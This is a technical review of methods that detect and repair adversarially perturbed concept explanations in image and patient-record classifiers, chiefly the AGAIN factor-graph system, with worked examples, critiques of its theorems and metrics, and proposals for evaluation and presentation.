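Two types of rule connect such detectors to the corrected output. A preventive rule states a necessary condition, for example that a stop sign must be an octagon. A permissive rule states a sufficient condition, for example that a sign with the word "STOP" is a stop sign. Another factor favours agreement with the classifier. The factors for the attacked speed-limit sign add up as follows, using invented weights.

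| Factor | Output "stop sign" | Output "no stop sign" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the classifier (1.0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| A stop sign is an octagon (2.0) | 0 | 2.0 |
| The word "STOP" implies a stop sign (1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The probability of a stop sign is $e^{2.5}/(e^{2.5}+e^{3.5})$, or 27%, so the graph overrides the classifier's prediction. The permissive rule distinguishes between the two labels only when the detector finds the word, so here it adds the same amount to both totals. In practice, Gürel and colleagues learn the weights from a mixture of clean and attacked examples, which gives more influence to detectors that remain accurate under attack.

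In tests on 12 types of German road sign, the method raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 43.1% to 71.8% under an L-infinity attack with a budget of 8. In simulated fog, which the classifier had not been trained to withstand, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 77.0%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about one percentage point. The L-infinity attack used only the main classifier's gradients, so its perturbations were not designed to fool the detectors. An attacker who also targeted the octagon detector would probably reduce accuracy further.

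*Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) also puts each network's confidence into the graph. If a network gives a label the probability $p$, the label's variable gets a factor with weight $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Without any rules, the graph returns $p$ unchanged. If one network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and another gives "animal" only 0.2, adding the rule "every dog is an animal" with a weight of 10.5 lowers the first to 0.64 and raises the second to 0.71, which makes them compatible.

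They aimed to certify predictions. Smoothing limits how far a small perturbation can move each network's probability, and their algorithm bounds how far those movements can change the graph's output. They prove that this problem is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical problem. The normaliser includes every possible assignment of the variables, and the number of assignments doubles with each added variable. *CARE* (2022) approximates the calculation with a graph neural network to make it practical for larger problems. *COLEP* uses probabilistic circuits, a type of model that allows exact and efficient calculation.

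### Rules about concepts and classes

AGAIN, the system of Li and colleagues, attaches a factor graph to a concept bottleneck model. The graph has a variable for each concept and each class. A concept's variable is 1 if the concept's score exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the graph treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 alike, unlike the graph of Yang and colleagues. The predicted class's variable is 1 and every other class's is 0. Li and colleagues assume that the perturbation has not changed the prediction, so AGAIN never changes the class variables.

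There are two types of rule. A coexistence rule, written $A \Leftrightarrow B$, holds if both variables are 1 or both are 0. An exclusion rule, written $A \oplus B$, holds if exactly one of them is 1. This is stricter than everyday exclusion, because a rule that "hooked beak" excludes "straight beak" is broken for a bird with neither.

The two-way rules also cause problems when several classes share a concept. Suppose that crows, ravens and blackbirds each have an equally weighted coexistence rule with "black wing", and that the model predicts "crow". If "black wing" is present, it satisfies the crow rule but breaks the other two, because the variables for raven and blackbird are 0. If it is absent, only the crow rule is broken. So if the published definitions are followed literally, the rules for species the model did not predict can outweigh the rule for the species it did. One-way rules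 such as "if crow, then black wing" avoid this, because they hold automatically for every other species. The software presumably does something similar, because the reported repairs could hardly work otherwise. A developer who builds the graph from the published definitions should either use one-way rules for classes or apply only the rules of the predicted class.

For the CUB birds, the rules come from experts' scores, from 0 to 100, for the association between each species and each concept. A score near 100 becomes a coexistence rule, a score near 0 becomes an exclusion rule, and a score near 50 produces no rule. To find rules between concepts, Li and colleagues list each concept's scores for all 200 species and correlate the lists. A correlation above 0.8 gives a coexistence rule, and one below −0.5 gives an exclusion rule.

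They also used hospital records, from which the model predicts an early warning score between 0 and 15, and images each made by joining four handwritten digits. In these images, the concepts are the digits and the classes are particular combinations of them.

| | Birds (CUB) | Patient records | Composite digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 11,788 | 17,289 | 79,261 |
| Concepts | 112 | 22 | 10 |
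| Classes | 200 | 16 | 12 |
| Rules between classes and concepts | 11,300 | 144 | 33 |
| Rules between concepts | 3,763 | 35 | 13 |
| All rules | 15,063 | 179 | 46 |

The bird rules cover about half of all species-concept pairs and 61% of all concept pairs, surprisingly many given the strict cut-offs for correlation. Each rule's weight lies between 0 and 1. For birds, the weights come directly from the experts' scores. The other two datasets have no such scores, so Li and colleagues choose the weights that make the concepts of unperturbed training examples most probable given their classes.

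### Deciding whether an explanation is illogical

A small example with invented weights shows how AGAIN detects a problem. The model has predicted "crow", and the graph has three rules:

- "black wing" coexists with "crow" (0.9)
- "red breast" and "crow" exclude each other (0.8)
- "black wing" and "red breast" exclude each other (0.5)

With the class fixed, there are four possible explanations.

| Black wing | Red breast | Weight of satisfied rules | Probability |
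|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.2 | 0.588 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.160 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.145 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.107 |

AGAIN accepts an explanation if its probability is more than 0.9 times the highest possible probability. The cut-off here is 0.9 × 0.588 = 0.529. If an attacker adds "red breast" to the explanation of a crow, the probability falls to 0.160 and AGAIN flags the explanation.

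The program doesn't need the probabilities to make this decision. Let $W$ be the weight of the rules that the explanation satisfies, $W_{\max}$ the highest weight that any explanation can reach for this class, and $Z$ the normaliser. Since $Z$ appears on both sides of the condition, it cancels:

$$\frac{e^{W}}{Z} > 0.9\,\frac{e^{W_{\max}}}{Z} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad W > W_{\max} + \ln 0.9 = W_{\max} - 0.105$$

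This avoids summing over the roughly $5 \times 10^{33}$ possible assignments of 112 concepts. The program still needs $W_{\max}$, which is the total of the weights if one explanation can satisfy all the rules at once. Finding it requires a search if some rules conflict.

Li and colleagues set the threshold below 1 because even unperturbed explanations rarely satisfy every rule, and they wanted to allow violations of low-weight rules. The condition shows that a threshold of 0.9 is still strict, since it allows a loss of only 0.105 in rule weight. An explanation may break one rule of weight 0.10 but not one of weight 0.11, whether the graph has 46 rules or 15,063. Allowing a loss of 1 would require a threshold of 0.37. A developer may find it easier to choose the permitted loss directly and increase it until most unperturbed explanations pass.

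### Repairing the explanation

The repair starts from the broken rules. For each one, the program tries flipping each of its concepts, and both together if it has two. Every trial $t$ gets a score for the change in satisfied weight across all the rules that involve the flipped concepts:

$$s_t = \sum_{j} w_j \big(\psi_j^{t} - \psi_j\big)$$

Here $\psi_j$ is the value of rule $j$ before the flip and $\psi_j^t$ is its value afterwards. The program keeps the highest-scoring trial for each broken rule, then applies all these changes together.

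In the flagged explanation, both "black wing" and "red breast" are present. This breaks both exclusion rules. The possible changes have the following effects.

| Change | Black wing with crow | Red breast excluded by crow | Black wing excludes red breast | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "red breast" | 0 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Remove "black wing" | −0.9 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Remove both | −0.9 | +0.8 | 0 | −0.1 |

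The rule between the class and "red breast" allows only removing "red breast". The rule between the two concepts allows all three changes, and removing "red breast" has the highest gain. Both rules therefore lead to the same repair, which restores the explanation with a probability of 0.588.

This follows the pseudocode in the appendix. In the main text, the condition is reversed, and the program visits the satisfied rules instead. In this example, it would visit only the rule between "black wing" and "crow", where the only possible change is to remove "black wing". That would leave a crow with a red breast and no black wings, the least probable of the four explanations. The main text must therefore contain a misprint. A comparison of repair strategies elsewhere in the appendix also starts from the broken rules.

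AGAIN works well when only one concept is wrong and the rules are compatible, because every broken rule involves that concept and flipping it satisfies them all. With several wrong concepts, the result depends on how the changes combine. Suppose two concepts each have a coexistence rule with the class (weight 0.5 each) and another with each other (weight 0.9), and an attacker has removed both concepts. Restoring only one satisfies a rule of weight 0.5 but breaks the rule of weight 0.9. AGAIN still keeps that change because it is the only one available for the rule linking the concept to the class, and applying both changes gives the correct explanation.

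If the two concepts instead exclude each other, with the same weights, the procedure restores too many concepts. Restoring one concept gains 1.4, since it satisfies a class rule and the exclusion rule. But each class rule requires a different concept, so AGAIN restores both and breaks the exclusion rule again. The total gain is then only 1.0, and the explanation would still fail the test. Such conflicts can easily occur among thousands of rules derived from statistics. The pseudocode doesn't check the combined result, but a developer could rerun the test after the repair and undo changes that lower the total.

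Finally, AGAIN replaces only the scores of the flipped concepts and passes the full list to the part of the model that predicts the class. Li and colleagues encode a flipped concept as −1 if it is now present and 1 if it is now absent. If a higher score means that a concept is more likely to be present, this would reverse the repair, so the signs are probably swapped.

The repair takes little computation. Li and colleagues count at most eight logical rules for each pair of concepts and three trials for each rule, which gives an upper limit of $12M(M-1)$ trials for $M$ concepts. For 112 concepts that is about 149,000, but the actual number is far smaller because the program tries only the broken rules. They report that detection and repair add milliseconds to the running time, which grows with the number of concepts but not exponentially.

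### How well the repaired explanations follow the rules

To measure comprehensibility, Li and colleagues use a logical satisfaction score, the rule-agreement score on which retrained models had gained almost nothing under unknown perturbations. They define it as the average over all test examples of

$$\frac{\exp\big(\sum_i w_i \psi_i\big)}{\prod_i w_i e}$$

and state that its maximum is 1, for an explanation that satisfies every rule. The printed formula doesn't have this maximum. For the crow with black wings and no red breast, it gives 9.03/7.23, or 1.25. Dividing by $\exp(\sum_i w_i)$ instead would give a maximum of 1, and the crow with a red breast would score $e^{-1.3}$, or 0.27. But on CUB, an explanation with 20 wrong concepts breaks hundreds of rules, so this version would be practically zero unless the weights were tiny. The reported scores, on a scale up to 100, are therefore useful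 for comparing methods on the same rules, but they are not the percentage of rules satisfied.

The experiments used confounding attacks, which both remove and add concepts. Unlike the basic concept bottleneck model, AGAIN scored almost the same at every budget under unknown perturbations of CUB images, with 94.5 at a budget of 4 and 92.1 at 32. Its score at a budget of 32 was similar under the known perturbation, at 91.5, because AGAIN doesn't train on any perturbations, known or unknown.

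Li and colleagues also compared AGAIN with six other methods that use domain knowledge. They attached C-HMCNN's rule layer to the concept model, and did the same with MBM, a multi-label method that represents labels as boxes in a vector space. The strongest results at a budget of 32 under the unknown perturbation are listed below, along with those of Melacci and colleagues' alarm.

| Method | Rule agreement | Concepts correct |
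|---|---|---|
| Alarm of Melacci and colleagues | 73.7 | 80.3% |
| C-HMCNN | 85.0 | 83.5% |
| MBM | 85.7 | 82.7% |
| AGAIN | 92.1 | 93.9% |

The eight adversarially retrained concept models got between 78.9% and 81.5% of the concepts right. On an average photograph, they got 21 to 24 of the 112 concepts wrong, compared with about 7 for AGAIN. Concept accuracy is stronger evidence than rule agreement, because the repair directly increases the number of rules satisfied, while the concept labels are at least formally separate from the rules.

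AGAIN also did best on the patient records, with a rule agreement of 92.3 against 84.4 for MBM. There was little left to repair on the composite digits, where AGAIN reached 97.8 and the alarm 96.7 at a budget of 8, the highest at which Li and colleagues compared the methods' rule agreement.

Li and colleagues removed one type of rule at a time to find out which knowledge mattered. These are the CUB scores under the unknown perturbation, with MBM for comparison.

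| Rules in the graph | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 | Budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2 | 77.4 | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| Between concepts only | 91.4 | 86.8 | 82.6 | 80.1 |
| Between classes and concepts only | 92.5 | 89.5 | 85.5 | 84.0 |
| Both types | 94.5 | 93.3 | 93.8 | 92.1 |
| MBM | 93.5 | 90.3 | 88.7 | 85.7 |

Either type of rule alone more than doubles the score at the largest budget. Li and colleagues say that MBM and C-HMCNN use only rules between concepts. When AGAIN is limited to this type of rule, it scores lower than MBM at every budget. Its lead therefore seems to come from the rules that link concepts to the predicted class, not from a better way of applying rules.

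The weights also contribute. When Li and colleagues used the rules without a factor graph, and so without different levels of confidence, the score at a budget of 32 was 86.1 instead of 92.1. The difference was smaller on the digits, whose rules are nearly all certain.

AGAIN flagged 98.3% of the perturbed CUB images at a budget of 32 and passed 98.7% of the unperturbed ones, which is a high share for a test that allows so little lost weight. False alarms still matter if attacks are rare. If an attacker perturbed 10 out of 1,000 photographs, AGAIN would flag about 10 perturbed and 13 unperturbed ones, so more than half of the repairs would alter explanations that nobody had attacked.

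### What the two theorems assume

Li and colleagues support the method with two theorems about concept accuracy, which they define as the product of the probabilities that each concept is correct. This product is much lower than the share of correct concepts reported in the experiments. If each of 112 concepts has a 93.9% probability of being correct, the product is below 0.1%.

The first theorem gives a lower bound on this accuracy. It assumes that every rule has its optimal weight and that the rules, on average, favour a concept's true value over the false one, whether the concept is present or absent. The proof also assumes that the rules contribute independently, because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random quantities strays from its average.

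The second theorem states that the bound rises with the number of rules, $N$. Let $\Theta^T$ be the probability that a rule supports the concept's true value when it should, and $\Theta^F$ the probability that it supports the value when it should not. The theorem assumes that $\Theta^T$ is greater than $\Theta^F$ and that both stay the same for all the rules and under any perturbation. The bound for each concept is then

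$$1 - \exp\big(-2N(\Theta^T - \Theta^F)\big)$$

Li and colleagues take this formula from Gürel and colleagues, whose version squares the difference between the two probabilities. Squaring makes the bound much lower when rules are only slightly informative. For 20 rules and a difference of 0.1, the bound is 98% without the square and 33% with it. The squared bound still rises with the number of rules, but a developer would need 200 rules to reach 98%.

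Independence is harder to justify here than for road signs. Gürel and colleagues assume that separate detectors make independent errors, given the true class and whether the image has been attacked. In AGAIN, one network predicts all the concepts, and each bird concept appears in 168 rules on average. An attack that removes "black wing" affects all of its rules at once, so those rules aren't independent pieces of evidence.

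Accuracy can be high even when the bound on it is low. The retrained version of the basic concept model had no rules, and therefore a bound of zero, but still got 80.4% of the concepts right at a budget of 32. The zero bound therefore does not support Li and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy is always higher with the graph than without it. The theorems describe conditions under which more rules should help, and the evidence that they do comes from the experiments. When Li and colleagues gradually enlarged the graph, concept accuracy rose until the graph reached its full size and then levelled off.

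### Changing knowledge and wrong classes

Li and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. One is that a developer has to rebuild the graph when the domain knowledge changes. If a hospital revises its thresholds for abnormal blood pressure, for example, some rules and weights will need to change. This is usually less work than retraining a network, but a new concept would also require labelled examples and a concept predictor that can recognise it.

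The other limitation is that the repair depends on the predicted class being correct. Suppose a photograph shows a robin, the explanation correctly lists "red breast" without "black wing", and the model wrongly predicts "crow". The explanation breaks both rules that involve the class, so AGAIN adds "black wing" and removes "red breast". The new explanation satisfies every rule, raising the satisfied weight from 0.5 to the maximum of 2.2, but it is wrong about both features. In the CUB experiments, AGAIN predicted the correct species for only 59.6% of the images at a budget of 32.

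## Checking that a repaired explanation is true to the input and the model

The repaired explanation of the robin satisfies every rule but is wrong about both features, so checking a repair against the rules isn't enough. The recipient also needs to know whether the listed concepts appear in the input and whether the model's prediction depends on them.

### Scores that share the repair's assumptions

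Li and colleagues compute rule agreement from the same rules and weights that their program, AGAIN, uses to choose its changes. Repairs that satisfied every rule would get the top score even if they misdescribed every photograph. Holding some rules out of the graph and using them only for scoring would help a little, but on the CUB birds the held-out rules would largely repeat the others, because the rules between concepts come from the same expert scores as the rules between concepts and species.

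Concept accuracy is stronger evidence, but the usual CUB labels describe species rather than individual photographs. Koh and colleagues created these labels by majority vote and kept only the concepts present in at least ten species. Li and colleagues use the same number of concepts, and their results suggest that they used these labels. AGAIN gets 97.5% of the concepts right on unperturbed photographs. Two standard concept models trained by Saralajew and colleagues reached about 95% with species-level labels but only about 80% with labels for individual photographs.

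AGAIN's rules about classes restate part of a table of each species' labels, so any repair that makes a bird look more typical of its species scores higher on concept accuracy. Even a repair that restored all the species-level labels would disagree with the annotators of individual photographs on about 20 of the 112 concepts (18%). Based on the breakdown by Saralajew and colleagues, the repair would leave out roughly 13 concepts that the annotator saw and list roughly 7 that the annotator didn't see. Some of the disagreements are annotators' mistakes, since a single crowdworker labelled each photograph, but keeping only the annotations marked as most certain raised agreement only from 82% to 84%.

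A developer should score repairs against labels for individual inputs, and count helpful and harmful changes separately. Suppose an explanation has 20 wrong concepts. A repair that corrects 15 of them but makes 2 correct ones wrong leaves 7 errors. A repair that corrects 13 and makes none wrong also leaves 7. Both repairs give the same concept accuracy, but only the first adds false statements to the explanation.

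### When the predicted class is wrong

AGAIN treats the predicted class as correct, but it identifies the species in only 62.5% of unperturbed CUB photographs, and its class accuracy on the patient records is about 50%. Its concept accuracy is at least 93% on both datasets, with or without perturbations.

Under the unknown perturbation with a budget of 32, AGAIN misidentified 40.4% of the birds and got 6.1% of the concepts wrong. These figures are compatible because a wrong class usually shares most of its concepts with the right one. Even if all the wrong concepts belonged to misidentified birds, those birds would average 17 wrong concepts and 95 correct ones. Similarly, two patients whose early warning scores differ by one point probably have nearly the same vital signs.

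When a model confuses two similar classes, a person needs the concepts that differ between them to notice the mistake. If a model calls a raven a crow, most of the crow rules will do no harm, but a rule about tail shape could remove the raven's wedge-shaped tail from the explanation. Concept accuracy would fall by less than one point, but a birdwatcher would lose the best clue that the prediction is wrong.

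Li and colleagues don't report concept accuracy separately for correct and incorrect classes, which would show how often this happens. A developer can also test the original explanation against the rules for the model's second choice. Suppose the model labels a photograph "crow", but the explanation includes "red breast" and not "black wing". If those concepts satisfy the rules for "robin", the class is more likely to be wrong than the concepts.

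### True explanations that break the rules

An explanation can break a rule because the input is unusual or shows only part of its subject. The earlier example had three rules: "black wing" coexists with "crow" (0.9), "red breast" and "crow" exclude each other (0.8), and "black wing" and "red breast" exclude each other (0.5). If a photograph shows a crow with its wings out of view, an accurate concept model detects neither "black wing" nor "red breast".

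This explanation satisfies only the second rule, and its probability of 0.145 is below the cut-off of 0.529, so AGAIN flags it. Adding "black wing" gains 0.9 from the first rule and 0.5 from the third, more than any other change, and raises the probability to 0.588. The repaired explanation lists a feature that the photograph does not show.

The third rule contributes to this only because AGAIN's exclusion rules require exactly one of the two concepts to be present. If the rule instead required only that they not both be present, the explanation would satisfy it but would fall 0.9 short of the maximum weight, more than the permitted 0.105. AGAIN would still flag the explanation and add "black wing".

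Crows do have black wings, so the repair may suit someone who wants a description of the species, but it doesn't show what the model detected in the photograph. For a medical scan, the same procedure could add to the explanation a finding that usually accompanies the predicted disease but that this patient doesn't have.

AGAIN passed 98.7% of unperturbed CUB explanations, more likely because the concept model already fills in hidden features than because such cases are rare. Its training labels assign black wings to every crow, even when the wings are hidden. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) describes this behaviour in models trained on CUB. Even large masks over a body part hardly changed confident predictions about it, which implies that the models inferred, for instance, the colour of a tail from the colour of the chest. If the concept model reported fewer hidden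 features, AGAIN would wrongly change more of its true explanations.

A third value, "not visible", would avoid much of this problem. If the program ignores every rule that involves a hidden concept, only the rule between "red breast" and "crow" remains in the example. The original explanation satisfies that rule, so it passes unchanged. CUB has the data to train such a model because its annotators marked concepts they could not see. The third value does not help with birds that differ from most of their species, such as a crow with white feathers or a female whose plumage differs from the male's. For those birds, the developer needs weaker rules or separate rules for each variant.

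### Attacks that obey the rules

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacks in the AGAIN experiments are not designed around AGAIN's rules, so the experiments show only how well AGAIN handles an attacker who doesn't know about it.

An attacker who knows the rules could aim for a false explanation that satisfies them. The CUB graph allows this because about half of the species-concept pairs have no rule. An attacker could also make the repair add false concepts. Suppose "striped back" has one coexistence rule with "striped wing" and another with "striped breast", each with a weight of 0.6, and no other rule involves these concepts. The photograph shows no stripes, so all three concepts are absent and both rules hold. An attack then adds "striped wing" and "striped breast", which breaks both rules.

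| Change | Gain in satisfied weight |
|---|---|
| Remove "striped wing" | 0.6 |
| Remove "striped breast" | 0.6 |
| Add "striped back" | 1.2 |

AGAIN processes one broken rule at a time, and for both rules the best change is to add "striped back". The repaired explanation satisfies every rule but contains three false concepts instead of two. An attacker who also changed the predicted class would benefit even more, because the repair would add concepts that match the false class.

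No published study appears to have tested a rule-abiding attack on a system that repairs explanations. The closest test, in *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022), attacked models that label photographs. It compared ordinary attacks with attacks that respect a hierarchy of labels, using three recognition models and two collections of photographs, with 35 and 116 labels. A consistency check could detect the ordinary attacks, but the attacks that kept the labels consistent were highly successful and passed the check.

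Research on tables of network traffic supports the same caution. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) found that an attacker limited to five randomly chosen features could still produce adversarial examples. They conclude that constraints do not appear to make a domain robust.

Researchers who evaluate defences generally recommend assuming that the attacker knows the whole defence. For AGAIN, the test should therefore cover the concept model, the rules, the threshold and the repair together. The tester should count the false concepts that remain after the repair and take the worst result from several attacks, including some that need no gradients. Because AGAIN converts scores to zeros and ones, a gradient-based attack may fail for lack of a useful gradient even when the explanation is insecure. The tester can also raise the budget until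 the attack can replace the whole image, because an attack that still fails at that point is faulty.

### Plausible or faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithful explanations with plausible ones, which convince people. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who uses a model's prediction of reoffending, because the judge would believe it shows how the model reached its result. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

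Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that neither people's opinions of an explanation nor human-provided labels can measure faithfulness. People don't know how the model reasons, and a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should look wrong. By this standard, neither rule agreement nor concept accuracy measures faithfulness. Repair therefore carries a risk similar to that of smoothing, which can produce a steadier map that no longer describes the original model.

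Li and colleagues reply that AGAIN passes the repaired concepts back to the class predictor and uses them for the final prediction. The repaired explanation is therefore faithful to the last step. But the full sequence is circular. For the crow with hidden wings, the model first predicts "crow", the rules add "black wing" because of that prediction, and the model then predicts "crow" from a list that includes "black wing". An explanation that shows only the last step leaves out where "black wing" came from.

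Three tests can show how much the prediction depends on a repair:

1. Compare the class before and after the repair. If it changes, the rules that justified the repair belong to a class that the model no longer predicts, so the developer should withhold the repair.
2. Restore the original value of each changed concept, one at a time, and see whether the class changes. If it never does, the changes made the explanation more plausible without affecting the prediction.
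3. Cover the part of the image that a concept describes. If the concept's score does not fall, the model inferred the concept from something else.

The concept embedding model that Saralajew and colleagues examined fails the third test. Blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases but lowered the concept's score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by only 0.034 on average. The prediction therefore responded to evidence that the explanation barely reflected. The model also stores information about the species outside the concept scores. A simple classifier that received only the scores identified 69.7% of the birds, compared with 76.9% for the model itself. Repairing the scores would leave this other information unchanged.

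AGAIN has no such side route, because its class predictor receives only the concept scores. But those scores may carry information about the species that the visible concepts don't provide. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the concepts that annotators had marked in each photograph, and the best one identified only 37.5% of the birds, while AGAIN's accuracy is about 60%. The gap suggests that AGAIN's scores carry extra information but doesn't prove it, because the annotations contain errors and a graded score can legitimately hold more detail than a yes or no.

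*Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) compared explanation methods on language tasks, using explanations written by GPT-4 as the standard for plausibility. It suggests that methods could score highly on both faithfulness and plausibility. This supports building models that rely on sensible evidence, but it doesn't justify editing an explanation when the model relied on something else.

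### Wrong concepts that satisfy every rule

Even an unedited explanation that satisfies every rule can be wrong about the input, because the rules do not determine what a concept score responds to. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies models that learn concepts from class labels and fixed rules, usually without concept labels. Such a model has a reasoning shortcut if its concepts differ from the true ones but it still fits the training labels as well as possible.

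In their example, a self-driving car must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the road. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will always stop when it should. The mistake becomes dangerous when an ambulance uses the same concepts with an extra rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency.

Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting the ways a model can assign concepts and still get every label right. The car meets four situations, depending on whether the light is red and whether a pedestrian is present. With neither, only one pair of concept values gives the right decision. In each of the other three situations, three pairs do. This gives $1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ possible models with perfect decisions, only one of which has the right concepts. Extra requirements reduce the number of possible models.

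| Requirement | Models that meet it |
|---|---|
| Correct decisions for the car | 27 |
| Also a different pair of concept values for each situation | 6 |
| Instead, correct decisions for the car and the ambulance | 4 |
| Correct concept labels in all four situations | 1 |

More data of the same kind would not help, because all 27 models already make the right decision in every situation. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) makes the same point about exhaustive training data. Rules can also be too easy to satisfy. According to *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), a model can satisfy "if P, then Q" by never reporting P, without learning Q.

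AGAIN's concept model is trained on concept labels, the most effective remedy in the table, but its labels are species-level, which weakens the remedy. The small-patch model of Saralajew and colleagues often scored body concepts from the head. The patch behind a score was close to the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. Labels for individual photographs changed these figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. A "black wing" score that depends on the head can satisfy every rule about black wings, because the rules use only the score's value.

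Such concepts also make human corrections less reliable. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) lists intervention and debugging among the uses that work less well when a concept's meaning is unclear. If the class predictor has learned to use the "black wing" score as information about the head, a person who changes the score after looking at the wing gives the predictor a value with a different meaning.

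Developers can check the rules for this problem before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries, where swapping two concepts leaves every rule satisfied, and gives an algorithm for checking whether a set of rules allows only the intended concepts. After training, they can compare the model's concepts with labels for individual inputs. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) provides tasks for this comparison and also covers concept bottleneck models.

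### Whether people make better decisions

No user study appears to have tested whether stable or rule-abiding explanations help people make better decisions. Studies of other explanations give mixed results. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) argues that good interpretability may not be enough, since more relevant information doesn't always lead people to decide better. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), text explanations did not consistently improve users' impressions of the system's accuracy, and users' ratings varied widely.

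*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) reports a more favourable result. Participants saw a photograph, the system's label, its confidence and, for some systems, an explanation, then judged whether the label was right. The task is useful for testing repairs because it measures people's decisions instead of their satisfaction.

An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions with highlighted words and make better decisions, even though neither kind of highlighting describes how the model works.

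Repair could make wrong predictions harder to notice. An odd explanation is often a sign of a wrong prediction, and a repair that makes every explanation look sensible removes that sign. For example, a birdwatcher who reads "crow: red breast, no black wing" has a reason to doubt the label, but loses it if the repair changes the explanation to "crow: black wing, no red breast". A study could test this by showing one group the original explanation, a second group only the repaired one, and a third group both, with the broken rules marked. It should report separately how often each group rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, because repair could lead people to accept more of both.

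### Showing the original, the flag and the repair together

Until such a study exists, the safest course is to present a repair as a suggestion and keep the original explanation visible. For each input, the system can follow these steps:

1. Save the original concept scores and mark any concepts whose evidence is out of view.
2. Check the rules, leaving out those that involve hidden concepts. If any important rule is broken, show which one.
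3. Test the original explanation against the model's second choice of class. If it fits that class better, question the prediction before proposing a repair.
4. Propose changes, label each one as inferred from a rule, and check the complete repaired list against the rules again.
5. Run the class predictor on both lists. If the classes differ, withhold the repair and send the case to a person.

For a photograph of a crow with a red ribbon across its chest, the result might look like this, with invented scores.

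| Shown to the recipient | Content |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Crow |
| Original explanation | Black wing (0.93), red breast (0.58) |
| Flag | "Red breast" conflicts with "crow" and with "black wing" |
| Proposed repair | Remove "red breast" (inferred from the rules) |
| Prediction after the repair | Crow |

The repaired explanation describes the bird correctly, but the original shows that the model treated the ribbon as plumage. A developer who saw only the repaired explanation would not learn of that error.
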